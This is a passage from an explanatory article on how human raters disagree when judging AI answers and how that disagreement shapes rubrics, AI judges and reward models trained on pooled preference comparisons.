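Suppose a user asks for an email that pretends to come from a bank and requests the reader's password. A rater should prefer a well-written email to a refusal under the training instructions, but prefer the refusal under the evaluation instructions. If every rater followed both sets of instructions perfectly, agreement would be 100% each time, with opposite results. The agreement rates alone would not show that the standard had changed.

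Instructions also determine whether a developer can sensibly combine datasets. A fluent but false answer could count as helpful under the BeaverTails instructions, which leave out correctness, while Anthropic's workers had reason to reject it. A reward model trained on both sets of comparisons would have to fit both standards with one score.

Raters can apply similar instructions differently. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues used raters from two companies. Scale AI's raters judged answers to general, scientific and programming questions, and Translated's raters judged answers to questions in languages other than English. Both groups graded pairs of answers from −3 to +3 under largely the same guidelines. Scale AI's raters most often found one answer clearly better, so their average grades cluster around −2 and +2. Translated's raters more often said "slightly better", and their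 average grades cluster around 0.

Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgments. They also suggest that the multilingual questions may have been easier, so the answers differed less. Those questions came from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT from before April 2023. Grades in an earlier NVIDIA dataset with questions from ShareGPT also cluster around 0, which supports this explanation. But the programming questions came from ShareGPT too, and their grades cluster around −2 and +2, so the source of the questions can't be the whole explanation, although programming questions may produce clearer winners.

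If the companies' habits differ, a 2 from one group may mean the same as a 1 from the other. This matters little to a developer who uses only the direction of each preference, but one who gives strong preferences more weight would also give more weight to Scale AI's raters.

### OpenAI's rating procedure in 2026

OpenAI's more recent instructions have leaked. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, published by the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) reported that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to judge answers to real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor reads the conversation, summarizes what the user wants, and then rates and critiques a set of answers.

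The French technology site Clubic gives more details from the same investigation. The summary is one sentence long, and the contractor compares four answers. The contractor notes at least three points on which the answers match or depart from the behavior OpenAI wants, and scores each answer from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve). Contractors take particular care with medical, legal and financial answers that don't cite sources.

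Raters may prefer different answers because they interpret the user's aim differently, and definitions can't solve that. Writing down the aim helps because the developer can see, for example, that one rater wrote "wants to learn how to boil an egg" and another wrote "wants to check the time". Contractors also sometimes see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, so they may have to guess less. Physicians were much more likely to disagree about medical answers when context was missing, which suggests that such context could matter more than a longer definition.

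Some of the rules are quite specific. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), ChatGPT may say that it found information, but it may not talk about its tastes "as a chef". Raters should find that easy to check. One of the guides Cox saw also requires answers to be "clear, natural and appropriately warm", and raters will probably find it harder to agree on that. One rater may find a sentence of sympathy appropriate where another finds it excessive, and both would be following the guide.

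### Shifting rules, short deadlines and raters who ignore the task

Raters can only apply instructions that they have time to read and that stay the same long enough to learn. According to one contractor in IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, the project's guidelines change often and have at times contradicted one another. Two raters who learned the rules a month apart could disagree because each is correctly following a different version. Calibration involves frequent revision, so a developer who fixes unclear rules quickly will also cause some of this disagreement.

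Deadlines make long instructions harder to use. In *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, the sociologist Casilli quotes a newspaper interview with a contractor who rated Google's AI products. She had to complete dozens of tasks a day, with ten minutes for each, and said the pressure led to anxiety and panic attacks.

Ten minutes is enough for the egg answers but not for many other comparisons. An average item in HelpSteer3-Preference, including the conversation and both answers, has about 6,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 words. Reading it once takes about four minutes, so a rater with a ten-minute limit would have about six minutes to check facts, consult the guidelines and write a justification. More time doesn't guarantee agreement, since raters in GDPval sometimes disagreed even in hour-long comparisons.

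Some raters don't try to follow the instructions. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes someone who had rated answers for several AI companies and either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer. Other contractors lost their jobs for having an AI system do the work. On OpenAI's projects, a second layer of contractors reviews the first layer's work and looks for signs of AI use, such as repetitive wording and suspiciously fast completion.

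Random choices lower agreement between raters, so a developer might notice them, but copying from an AI system could raise it. Two raters who paste in the same chatbot's verdict will usually agree with each other. Each will probably also seem consistent when shown the same pair of answers again, so they may look like the best-calibrated raters in the project.

### Whether higher agreement only shows obedience

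Honest raters can also agree without telling the developer anything about what people want. Without instructions, 60% of raters choose the long egg answer and two raters agree 52% of the time. If the developer tells them to prefer the shorter answer whenever both are correct, and each rater has a 90% chance of following the rule each time, agreement and repeat consistency both rise to 82%. But raters now choose the short answer 90% of the time, although most would rather have the long one. An instruction to prefer the answer that explains more would have raised agreement just as much, and the long answer would have won.

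A rule can make raters agree more with each other, and with their own earlier ratings, either by clarifying their judgment or by replacing it, and neither kind of agreement is enough to tell which happened. Likewise, the rise in agreement from 73.9% to 93.7% in the hate speech experiment shows that people can apply a detailed standard, which is what Röttger and colleagues set out to test, but it isn't evidence that the standard was a good one.

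The BeaverTails project gave raters a strong incentive to agree with the researchers, who hired people whose answers matched their own and then rejected work that didn't match. The researchers said they didn't demand more than 90% agreement partly because doing so risked adding their own biases. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their method aligned InstructGPT with the preferences of a particular group, mostly their raters and researchers, and not with human values in general.

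A developer still has to choose some standard, because the assistant's answer to the egg question must be short, long or something in between. If the developer gives raters no instructions, the standard depends on who took the job and how each rater understood "helpful". Those raters' preferences may be no closer to users' than the developer's are, and nobody can look up the standard they applied.

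People can read a written standard and object to it, which Röttger and colleagues consider one of the main advantages of the prescriptive approach. Under the BeaverTails guidelines, for example, raters were to label an answer safe even though it wrongly described January 6, 2021 as the day of a presidential election in Ukraine, because the mistake didn't concern personal safety, law or morality. A reader may well think false claims about elections can do harm, and can object to the rule because Ji and colleagues published it.

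This defense is much weaker when the standard is secret. Users of ChatGPT could not have objected to the Project Lily guides before 404 Media obtained them. A published standard can still be unfair. Röttger and colleagues warn that choosing one belief to write down can leave out minority views. They recommend a varied group of raters even when everyone must follow the same rules, because raters will use their own judgment where the rules are incomplete.

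The objection also matters more for some rules than for others. NVIDIA told HelpSteer3-Preference raters to mark down answers in the wrong language, and few users would object to that. But a rule that shorter answers are better would override a preference that many users hold. A developer could find out which kind of rule it has written by showing some of the same pairs to users, without instructions, and comparing their choices with the trained raters'. If trained raters agree with one another 90% of the time but their majority often rejects the answer that most users chose, the instructions have taught them to agree on something other than which answer users find more helpful.

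## Whether checklists and AI judges remove the problem

A developer can also replace the overall verdict with a rubric, in which each criterion has a weight. A rater or an AI judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the answer's score is

score = total weight of the criteria it meets / total weight of all the criteria

Even if people agree on every check, somebody still has to decide how much each one counts. Suppose a cooking teacher and a busy cook compare the two earlier egg answers against the same four criteria.

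| Criterion | Long answer (A) | Short answer (B) | Teacher's weight | Cook's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the right times | Met | Met | 5 | 5 |
| Says when to start timing | Met | Not met | 2 | 1 |
| Says what to do with the egg afterwards | Met | Not met | 2 | 1 |
| Has no more than ten words | Not met | Met | 1 | 3 |

The teacher and the cook agree on all eight checks, so their kappa is 1. But A wins 90% to 60% with the teacher's weights, and B wins 80% to 70% with the cook's. A developer who measured only their agreement on the checks would conclude that they had no disagreement.

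Giving every criterion the same weight is also a choice, and A would then win by 75% to 50%. If the rubric's writer split the third criterion in two, one for mentioning cold water and one for explaining why it helps, A's lead would grow to 80% against 40%, although neither answer had changed. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) describes how several minor criteria can together outweigh an essential one, and how overlapping criteria give credit for the same thing twice. It proposes estimating the weights from the request and the rubric, so that the scores rank answers as people would. No single set of weights could match both the teacher's ranking and the cook's.

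### Training on rubrics

DeepMind tried an early form of this method with Sparrow, a chatbot from 2022. Raters chose which answer they preferred and separately judged whether Sparrow had broken particular rules, such as a ban on threats. In OpenAI's rule-based rewards, from 2024, a language model checked answers for features such as an apology or a judgmental tone, and OpenAI added a weighted sum of the results to the reward model's score. Both projects used general rules, mostly about safety, rather than criteria written for each question.

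Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used a separate rubric for every question in medicine and science. A language model read a reference answer and wrote the criteria, an average of about seven or eight per question. One question was how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood was too acidic. In its rubric, recommending about 150 mEq (a unit of dose) had a weight of 5, explaining why doctors begin with only a partial correction 4, and interpreting one of the blood measurements 2. An AI judge applied the rubrics, and the researchers trained a small open model on the resulting scores.

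The best version of training on rubrics improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, compared with training on the same judge's overall scores from 1 to 10. HealthBench also grades answers against rubrics, so it probably favors a model trained on them. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is better evidence of a general improvement, because its questions have right answers.

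Some of the gain came from the reference answers. In another experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained models on several kinds of reward and tested them on 1,000 HealthBench conversations.

| What the AI judge used | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the question and answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
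| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

A rubric therefore added about eight points when there was no reference answer and about four when there was one.

In the version that worked best overall, the judge received the criteria, with labels such as "essential" and "optional", and gave one score from 1 to 10, which replaced the weighted sum. The judge was therefore giving an overall verdict again and deciding how to trade one criterion against another. Removing the labels didn't hurt, as the trained model scored 38.8% without them and 37.2% with them. Weights may matter little on average if the better medical answer usually meets more criteria of every kind, but they matter a great deal for pairs like the egg answers, where each answer meets a criterion that the other doesn't.

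Developers can also combine rubrics with rewards that software can check. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, describes work in which the combination produced better results than either alone.

### Disagreement about what to check

The teacher and the cook at least had the same list of criteria. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people write their own. Three people with experience of grading business school cases each read the same case, question and instructor's solution. Each then wrote a rubric before seeing and grading an AI model's answer. They did this for ten answers.

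On average, the graders' rubrics had 10.7 criteria, and two graders' rubrics for the same question differed in length by 3.6 criteria. Their scores for the same answer were within ten percentage points of each other only 47% of the time. On one case, the scores ranged from 0% to 100%. Nobody graded with a colleague's rubric, so some of this variation may come from how strictly each person applied their own criteria. But all three graders had read the same model solution, which should have made their rubrics more alike than rubrics written from scratch.

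The same three people agreed much more about rubrics they hadn't written. When Patel and colleagues showed them an automatically generated rubric for each question, they rated every one "acceptable" or "mainly acceptable". Similarly, the experts who built *PRBench* (2025), a test of legal and financial reasoning, agreed 93.9% of the time on whether rubrics were valid. But an expert who accepts a rubric confirms only that it is a reasonable way to grade the answer. The teacher and the cook might each accept the other's weights and still prefer their own.

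Rubric writers also leave out different things. Zhu and Lazar (*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, 2026) compared rubrics that philosophers and AI models wrote for the same moral dilemmas. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, rubrics from three leading models covered 84–89% of the content of the philosophers' rubrics. The researchers then picked 100 dilemmas on which the philosophers seemed to have the most points that the models' rubrics lacked. Even on these, a typical model's rubric included about five considerations missing from the philosopher's, and omitted about two that the philosopher had included. An answer gets no credit for a good point that its rubric omits.

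A developer can collect criteria from several authors, but has to decide what to do when the criteria conflict. In *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), a language model writes criteria in several roles, including a linguist and an AI researcher, and another step merges the lists, with instructions to keep only criteria that don't contradict one another. If the teacher asked for an explanation and the cook asked for no explanation, the merge could drop both criteria, and the reward would then ignore whether an answer includes an explanation.

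### How AI judges compare with people

An AI judge can apply a rubric or give an overall verdict millions of times at low cost, but it is most accurate where people agree. Subasic and colleagues grouped the replies in UPHELD by how many of the five raters had given the same score, then measured how often an AI judge matched the most common score.

| Raters who agreed | Judge's accuracy, yes-or-no verdicts | Judge's accuracy, 1-to-5 scores |
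|---|---|---|
| Two of five | 75.5% | 34% |
| Three or four of five | 80% | 38% |
| All five | 93% | 63% |

(On a yes-or-no question, at least three of five raters must agree, so the first group presumably comes from ratings with more levels.)

Lower accuracy on disputed items doesn't necessarily mean that the AI judge did worse on them. With the egg answers, a judge that always picked the more popular one would be marked wrong 32% of the time, because the majority of five raters picks the other answer that often. Human ratings are therefore a poor test of an AI judge on disputed items, where a developer would most like a second opinion.

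An AI judge can still predict the average human rating better than a single person does. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether assistants support their users' control over their own lives, for example by asking clarifying questions or leaving important decisions to the user. OpenAI's o3 model scored the answers, and 468 people scored 900 of them, with about five people per answer. Agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.583 between o3 and the average human score, compared with 0.320 between one person and the average of the others.

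This is good evidence that o3 predicted the average opinion better than one randomly chosen crowdworker did. This may be partly because individual ratings contain mistakes that averaging removes. Sturgeon and colleagues reviewed cases where o3 and the raters disagreed and usually sided with o3, suggesting that the raters lacked expertise or time. But a judge that predicts the average opinion well may not predict what a particular user wants.

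Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues point out in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) that the comparison is also easy to get wrong. An average of several ratings is less noisy than a single rating, so an AI judge has an advantage if researchers compare it with people's average rating but compare each person only with another individual. Sturgeon and colleagues compared both o3 and individual people with averages, so this affects their result very little. Mukherjee and colleagues used single ratings throughout to compare five AI judges with three human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. The table gives correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

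| What they judged | Judges with each other | People with each other | Judges with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the language was acceptable | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Whether the answer made things up | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Whether the answer met the task's requirements | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

On the first two questions, the judges agreed with each other about as much as people agreed with each other, but they agreed much less with people. They must have shared a standard that the people didn't, perhaps because AI models learn from similar data. Averaging more judges' verdicts would bring a developer closer to the judges' standard, not the human one. The gap was much smaller on the third question, about the task's requirements, which Mukherjee and colleagues describe as the only one of the three with a verifiable answer. When they compared the judges with the average of the three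 raters instead, the correlation on that question rose from 0.42 to 0.52, and the judges appeared to do better than people.

### Different judges, different weights

AI judges also disagree among themselves, often for the same reason as the teacher and the cook. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 AI judges choose between the answers in 50,013 pairs and compare each pair on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. On average, any two judges picked the same winner 74% of the time, about as often as two human raters do.

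Even when two judges picked different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. In one pair of home workout plans, 19 judges split 11 to 8 over which was better, although all 19 found the second plan more specific and nearly all found the first more insightful. Seven people showed the same pattern on 21 pairs that the researchers chose because AI judges disagreed about them. The people agreed on the winner 57.6% of the time and on the attributes 92.8% of the time.

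These figures probably overstate how much the judges agreed. The 85.9% covers only comparisons where each judge gave the same verdict with the answers in either order, which removed many doubtful cases. Agreement was also much lower on some important attributes. When judges picked different winners, they agreed only 66% of the time on which final answer was more correct and 64% on which was more factually accurate, so some of their disputes were about facts.

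Cao and colleagues then estimated how much weight each judge gave to each attribute. The weights were stable for each judge but differed between judges. One version of Google's Gemma model gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and another gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. A developer who picks a judge therefore also picks a set of weights, usually without seeing them. Adjusting the weights to fit a chosen set of labels raised the judges' average agreement with those labels from 66.5% to 72%, but the developer still has to decide whose labels to use.

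### Repeatable verdicts and "human-level" agreement

An AI judge can be far more consistent than a person. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five AI judges score some items three times. One of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, almost never changed its scores, because the researchers had set it to always choose its most probable output. This setting makes a judge repeat its mistakes along with its good decisions. A program that always picked the longer answer would also be perfectly consistent.

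People's lasting preferences matter to a developer because the assistant is supposed to serve people, but an AI judge's lasting preferences are useful only if they match what people want. Asking the judge the same question again can't show whether they do.

Getting AI judges to agree more with each other doesn't necessarily make them agree more with human experts. Han and Kim found the criteria on which their judges disagreed most and had a language model rewrite them more clearly. On a set of news summaries, agreement among the judges, measured by alpha, rose by 0.069 from 0.577, but their agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. On medical conversations and casual chat, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

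Developers often defend an AI judge by reporting that it agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. This is a low standard when people often disagree. On HealthBench, as Borgohain and Mariathas note, agreement ranged from 55% to 75% both between two physicians and between a model and a physician.

An AI judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, even if it doesn't understand the question. Suppose a judge always picks the long egg answer, which 60% of people prefer. It agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time, whereas two randomly chosen people agree only 52% of the time. The judge also makes the same choice every time, but that choice is wrong for every user who wants the short answer.

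More careful statistics don't fully solve this problem. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing a model with at least three people on 50 to 100 items, to see whether it matches the rest of the group at least as well as a randomly chosen member does. At least one model passed on nine of their ten datasets. But if every pair in a set divided people 60 to 40, a judge that always picked the more popular answer would probably also pass. For subjective tasks, Calderon and colleagues suggest a modified test that takes minority opinions into account. To use it, a developer has to keep each rater's verdicts, because a majority label doesn't record who disagreed.

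## What a reward model learns from raters who disagree

Developers usually train a reward model on data that doesn't identify who made each judgment. The data contains either one majority label for each pair of answers or all the raters' choices pooled together. Either way, a single set of scores has to fit people who chose differently, and what the scores mean depends on whether those people made mistakes or wanted different things.

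### Random errors shrink the gaps between scores

Independent mistakes bring the scores of two answers closer together, as an earlier example showed. If raters would choose answer A with probability p, but accidentally reverse a share ε of their choices, they end up choosing A with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε) × p

When raters reverse 20% of their choices by mistake, the 60–40 split over the egg answers becomes 56–44. The long answer still gets the higher score, as it would at any error rate below 50%. But a developer needs about 2.8 times as many comparisons to measure the smaller lead equally well.

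*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on HelpSteer2 after replacing varying shares of its labels with random ones. With the original labels, the model picked the better answer 84.3% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. Accuracy declined gradually as the share of random labels grew, and reached 53.2%, close to guessing, when every label was random. Accuracy held up best on safety judgments, where it stayed above 74% at every noise level except fully random labels, perhaps because the better answer is usually more obvious.

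A developer who knows the error rate can correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for a method that trains the assistant directly on comparisons, and it works for a reward model too:

corrected loss = ((1 − ε) × loss for the recorded choice − ε × loss for the opposite choice) / (1 − 2ε)

At an error rate of 50%, the labels contain no information and the formula divides by zero. At lower rates, it restores the original gap between the scores, but only if the reversed choices were mistakes. In the egg example, 40% of raters want the short answer. A developer who wrongly assumed an error rate of 20% would conclude that only 33% want it, and one who assumed 40% would conclude that nobody does.

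Estimates of the error rate vary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts it at 5–20% for most real data, while *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39% for HH-RLHF, the public dataset of Anthropic's early comparisons. The higher figure probably counts some real preferences as errors. If crowdworkers had mistakenly reversed 39% of their choices, researchers who never made a mistake would have agreed with them 61% of the time. Anthropic's researchers agreed with them about 63% of the time, even though the researchers presumably made some mistakes too.

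Errors are also unlikely to be evenly spread. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* points out that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement, and uneven errors can change the order of the scores. Suppose raters compare a long answer and a short answer with the same poor one. Without errors, the long answer would win 90% of the time and the short one 80%. If raters skim the long answer and reverse 30% of their choices about it, but only 5% of their choices about the short one, the long answer wins 66% of the time and the short one 77%. The reward model would then score the short answer higher, and more data of the same kind wouldn't help.

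### Pooled comparisons rank answers by Borda count

When raters have different preferences, a reward model's scores follow a voting rule that few developers chose deliberately. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that fitting a Bradley-Terry model to pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average rate of winning against the others.

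The theorem has four conditions:

- There is a finite set of possible answers, and raters are equally likely to compare any two of them.
- The developer has unlimited comparisons.
- The reward model can give each answer any score, whatever it gives the others.
- Training includes a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees a single best fit. Without the penalty, the result still holds whenever a best fit exists.

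To see why it is true, write r(a) for the score of answer a, p(a, b) for the share of raters who choose a over b, and σ(x) for 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the Bradley-Terry formula. At the best fit, a tiny change to any one score can't reduce the loss. For each pair, the slope of the loss as r(a) changes is the predicted win rate minus the actual one, σ(r(a) − r(b)) − p(a, b). Adding up these slopes and the slope of the penalty, and setting the total to zero, gives

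λ × r(a) + sum of σ(r(a) − r(b)) = sum of p(a, b)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Both sums run over every answer b, and it does no harm to include a itself, which adds one half to each side.

The left side is the same increasing function of r(a) for every answer, so an answer with a larger total on the right must have a higher score. That total is the answer's wins against all the others, so the scores and the Borda counts rank the answers in the same order.

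Real reward models don't meet these conditions exactly. They learn from limited data, and a change that raises one answer's score also affects similar answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a small simulation to check whether the result still held. Each option was a number between 0 and 1. Everyone valued an option below 0.8 at its own number. From 0.8 upward, half of people valued an option at twice its number and the other half valued it at zero, so the mean value kept rising smoothly. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count, which drops sharply at 0.8 because half of people prefer almost any other option.

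They also tried a case in which raters follow different instructions. Using HH-RLHF, they trained one reward model on judgments of helpfulness, one on judgments of harmlessness, and one on both. They had a language model relabel half the data so that the type of prompt wouldn't reveal which instruction applied. Then they tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer.

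| Training data | Scored the harmful answer higher | Matched people's choices on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model judged helpfulness nearly as well as the first model, but it scored the harmful answer higher for a quarter of the jailbreaks. Raters judging harmlessness would have rejected nearly all of those answers.

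### How the answer with the lowest average value can win

Borda count depends on how often people prefer an answer, not how strongly. For example, a question might have a short, a medium and a detailed answer, which two groups of raters value differently on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Value to 60% of raters | Value to 40% of raters | Mean value | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
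| Short | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.27 |
| Medium | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Detailed | 0.8 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.4 | −0.27 |

The larger group prefers the short answer to the medium one and the medium one to the detailed one. The smaller group has the opposite order, so every pair splits 60–40. The short answer wins both of its comparisons, the medium answer wins one, and the detailed answer wins none. The short answer therefore ranks first, although its mean value is by far the lowest.

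The medium answer is nearly ideal for everyone, but the comparisons don't show this because each choice counts as one vote, regardless of how much the rater gains. Someone in the larger group gains 0.1 by choosing short over medium, while someone in the smaller group gains 0.9 by choosing medium over short.

Training the assistant then makes matters worse. If it starts out giving the three answers equally often, the best response to these scores depends on β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model:

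| Penalty weight (β) | Short | Medium | Detailed | Average value to raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.79 |
| 1 | 43% | 33% | 25% | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 93% | 6% | less than 1% | 0.62 |
| 0 (no penalty) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.60 |

With a penalty weight of 0.1, training lowers the average value of the assistant's answers from 0.79 to 0.62. The average rises from 0.90 to 0.99 for the larger group but falls from 0.63 to 0.06 for the smaller one. Because the scores don't reflect how strongly raters feel, they rank the short answer first even though its mean value is lower. Optimization then turns a 60–40 preference for that answer into one the assistant gives 93% of the time. If the scores had been the mean values, training with the same penalty would have raised the average value to 0.88, and the assistant would have given the short answer about 3% of the time.

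Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, US government aid for low-income students. The assistant learns to mention the grants less. Most users benefit slightly, but some students don't find out how they could afford college.

Collecting more comparisons won't always show which answer is better on average. If answer A is worth 0 to everyone, answer B might be worth 3 to half of people and −1 to the rest, for a mean of 1, or 1 to half and −3 to the rest, for a mean of −1. People would split 50–50 in both cases, so their choices can't show whether B's mean is above or below A's. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this example to prove that no method can always rank answers by mean value from anonymous comparisons, however many are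 collected.

Mean value isn't obviously the right goal, though. Borda count is equivalent to ranking all the answers by their value to each person, then averaging each answer's ranks. This limits the influence of people with extreme preferences, which seems like a fault in the Pell Grant example. But Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to whoever feels most strongly could also be dangerous.

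### When inconsistent raters improve the ranking

The example assumes that people always choose the answer they value more, however small the difference. If they are less consistent when they care less, some of the missing information about strength of feeling returns. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, analyze this case. In their model, each person chooses x over y with probability

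σ(k × (value of x − value of y))

where a larger k means more consistent choices. With k at 5, someone in the larger group picks the short answer over the medium one only 62% of the time, because the two are worth almost the same to them. Someone in the smaller group picks medium over short 99% of the time. Pooled over both groups, the average win rates are 57% for medium, 52% for detailed and 41% for short, which is also the order of their mean values. The short answer comes first only if the larger group chooses it over the medium one more than about 83% of the time.

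Noise is useful when raters waver more between answers they find nearly equal, because the wavering shows how little the difference matters to them. In the small repeat test described earlier, participants repeated their strong preferences more often than their slight ones, which hints that people behave this way. An instruction that makes raters apply a rule with perfect consistency would remove this information. For example, raters who must always choose the shorter answer would choose it just as consistently when the difference hardly matters.

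Even so, Gölz and colleagues prove that when k is 5, the best answer's average value could be up to 6.4 times the Borda winner's. No method that collects only one comparison from each person can guarantee a ratio below about 2.5. Both limits rise as people become more consistent.

The loss also depends on which pairs of answers raters compare. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three answers, one of which appears in nearly every comparison although the starting model almost never gives it. The reward model's scores for the other two mainly reflect how each does against that one, and can put them in the wrong order. The assistant must still choose between those two, because the penalty keeps it close to the starting model. The loss of average value there can grow exponentially with k. Something similar could happen when developers train a new assistant on old comparisons of other models'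 answers. Gölz and colleagues do not establish how large the loss can be if the compared answers come from the starting model itself.

### Why raters could gain by misreporting

Voting theorists have long known that people can do better under Borda count by voting against their own preferences. In the example with three answers, the smaller group likes the detailed answer best, but honest choices lead to the short one, which is worth nothing to them. They could instead choose the medium answer over the detailed one. Medium would then beat detailed every time, and its average win rate would rise from 0.5 to 0.7, ahead of the short answer's 0.6. After training with the same penalty, the assistant would give the medium answer, which is worth 0.9 to the smaller group, about 95% of the time.

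The lie happens to raise the average value for everyone, but the larger group could lie too. If they chose the detailed answer over the medium one, against their own preference, the medium answer's average win rate would fall to 0.4 and the short answer would win again. The developer then could not learn what people want from either group's choices between the medium and detailed answers.

A paid rater has little reason to do this, because one person's choices barely affect a large dataset and the rater would have to know what the others prefer. Raters whose pay depends on passing quality checks have a stronger incentive to guess the expected answer. The risk is greater when a few people produce much of the data, or when the raters care about the result, such as activists or a company whose own model is in the comparison.

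Methods designed to be fairer to minorities have the same weakness. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example with two raters and a method meant to help whichever of them is worse off. If both are honest, the method picks an answer worth 1/2 to each. By misreporting their preferences, the first rater can make it pick an answer worth 3/4 to themselves and 3/8 to the second rater.

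### Majority labels and individual judgments

Developers who collect several judgments of each pair can train on all of them or keep only the majority label. Majority voting removes mistakes, but it also makes a divided group look united, so the reward model exaggerates the group's preference, and more so with more raters per pair. In a dataset with many pairs like the egg answers, which split people 60–40, a reward model trained on individual judgments would learn a score gap of 0.41 between the two kinds of answer. A majority of three raters picks the more popular answer 65% of the time, and training on those labels gives a gap of 0.61. With 65 raters per pair, the majority picks it 95% of the time and the gap is 2.9.

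Training on every judgment and training on majority labels can also rank answers differently, and majority labels aren't always worse. In another example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of people value answer A at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value answer B at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values answer C at 2. A has the highest mean value and beats each of the others 60–40. B loses to A but beats C 90–10, so its average win rate is 65%, compared with 60% for A, and training on every judgment ranks it first. Training on majority labels ranks A first because A wins both its comparisons.

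Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on new pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They measured how decisive each reward model was, meaning the average probability it gave to the answer it scored higher. No rater rejected the majority's choice in the agreed pairs, and most raters called the answers equal in the agreed ties.

| Pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all judgments | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all judgments |
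|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Disputed | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Strongly disputed | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |
| Agreed ties | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |

The models were almost as decisive on disputed pairs as on agreed ones, and when trained on MultiPref's majority labels, they were slightly more decisive on the disputed pairs. Differences of a point or two could easily be chance, because each dataset had only about 70 strongly disputed pairs. But a model that could distinguish disputed pairs should have given them clearly lower probabilities.

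Training on every judgment made the reward models less decisive overall (by 12 points for agreed pairs in MultiPref) but not noticeably better at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones. The training data contained the disagreement, but a reward model has to score the answers in a new pair from their text. If most raters tend to prefer longer answers, the model will learn to favor the longer answer in a new pair, whether or not that pair would divide people. A large difference between two answers can both divide raters and produce a large gap between the scores.

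Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small gap in reward predicts strong disagreement, using a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Their own Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. Two much larger public reward models also scored below 0.5 on MultiPref, at 0.49 and 0.40. A developer who sent only the pairs with the smallest gaps to additional raters would miss many of the disputes.

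More recent results on which labels to use are mixed. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares small reward models trained on the majority label with ones trained on the share of votes for each answer, which preserves the split. With MultiPref, majority labels did better on RewardBench (75.9% vs. 71.7%) but worse on a second benchmark (57.1% vs. 59.3%). With HelpSteer3, vote shares did slightly better on both. Fang and colleagues also confirmed that vote shares produce smaller gaps between scores, and reported that majority labels tended to make the predicted probabilities less accurate.

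Many datasets have only one judgment per pair, so a developer has no vote among raters to keep or discard. Padmakumar and colleagues compared the predictions of a reward model trained on such data with three people's estimates of how many out of ten users would prefer each answer. The correlation was 0.80 for questions with one correct answer and 0.57 for questions with several. On datasets that the model hadn't trained on, the correlations were 0.69 (based on only ten questions) and 0.25. The model was therefore a less reliable guide to users' preferences on questions where users were more likely to disagree.

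### Whether to train on pairs that raters dispute

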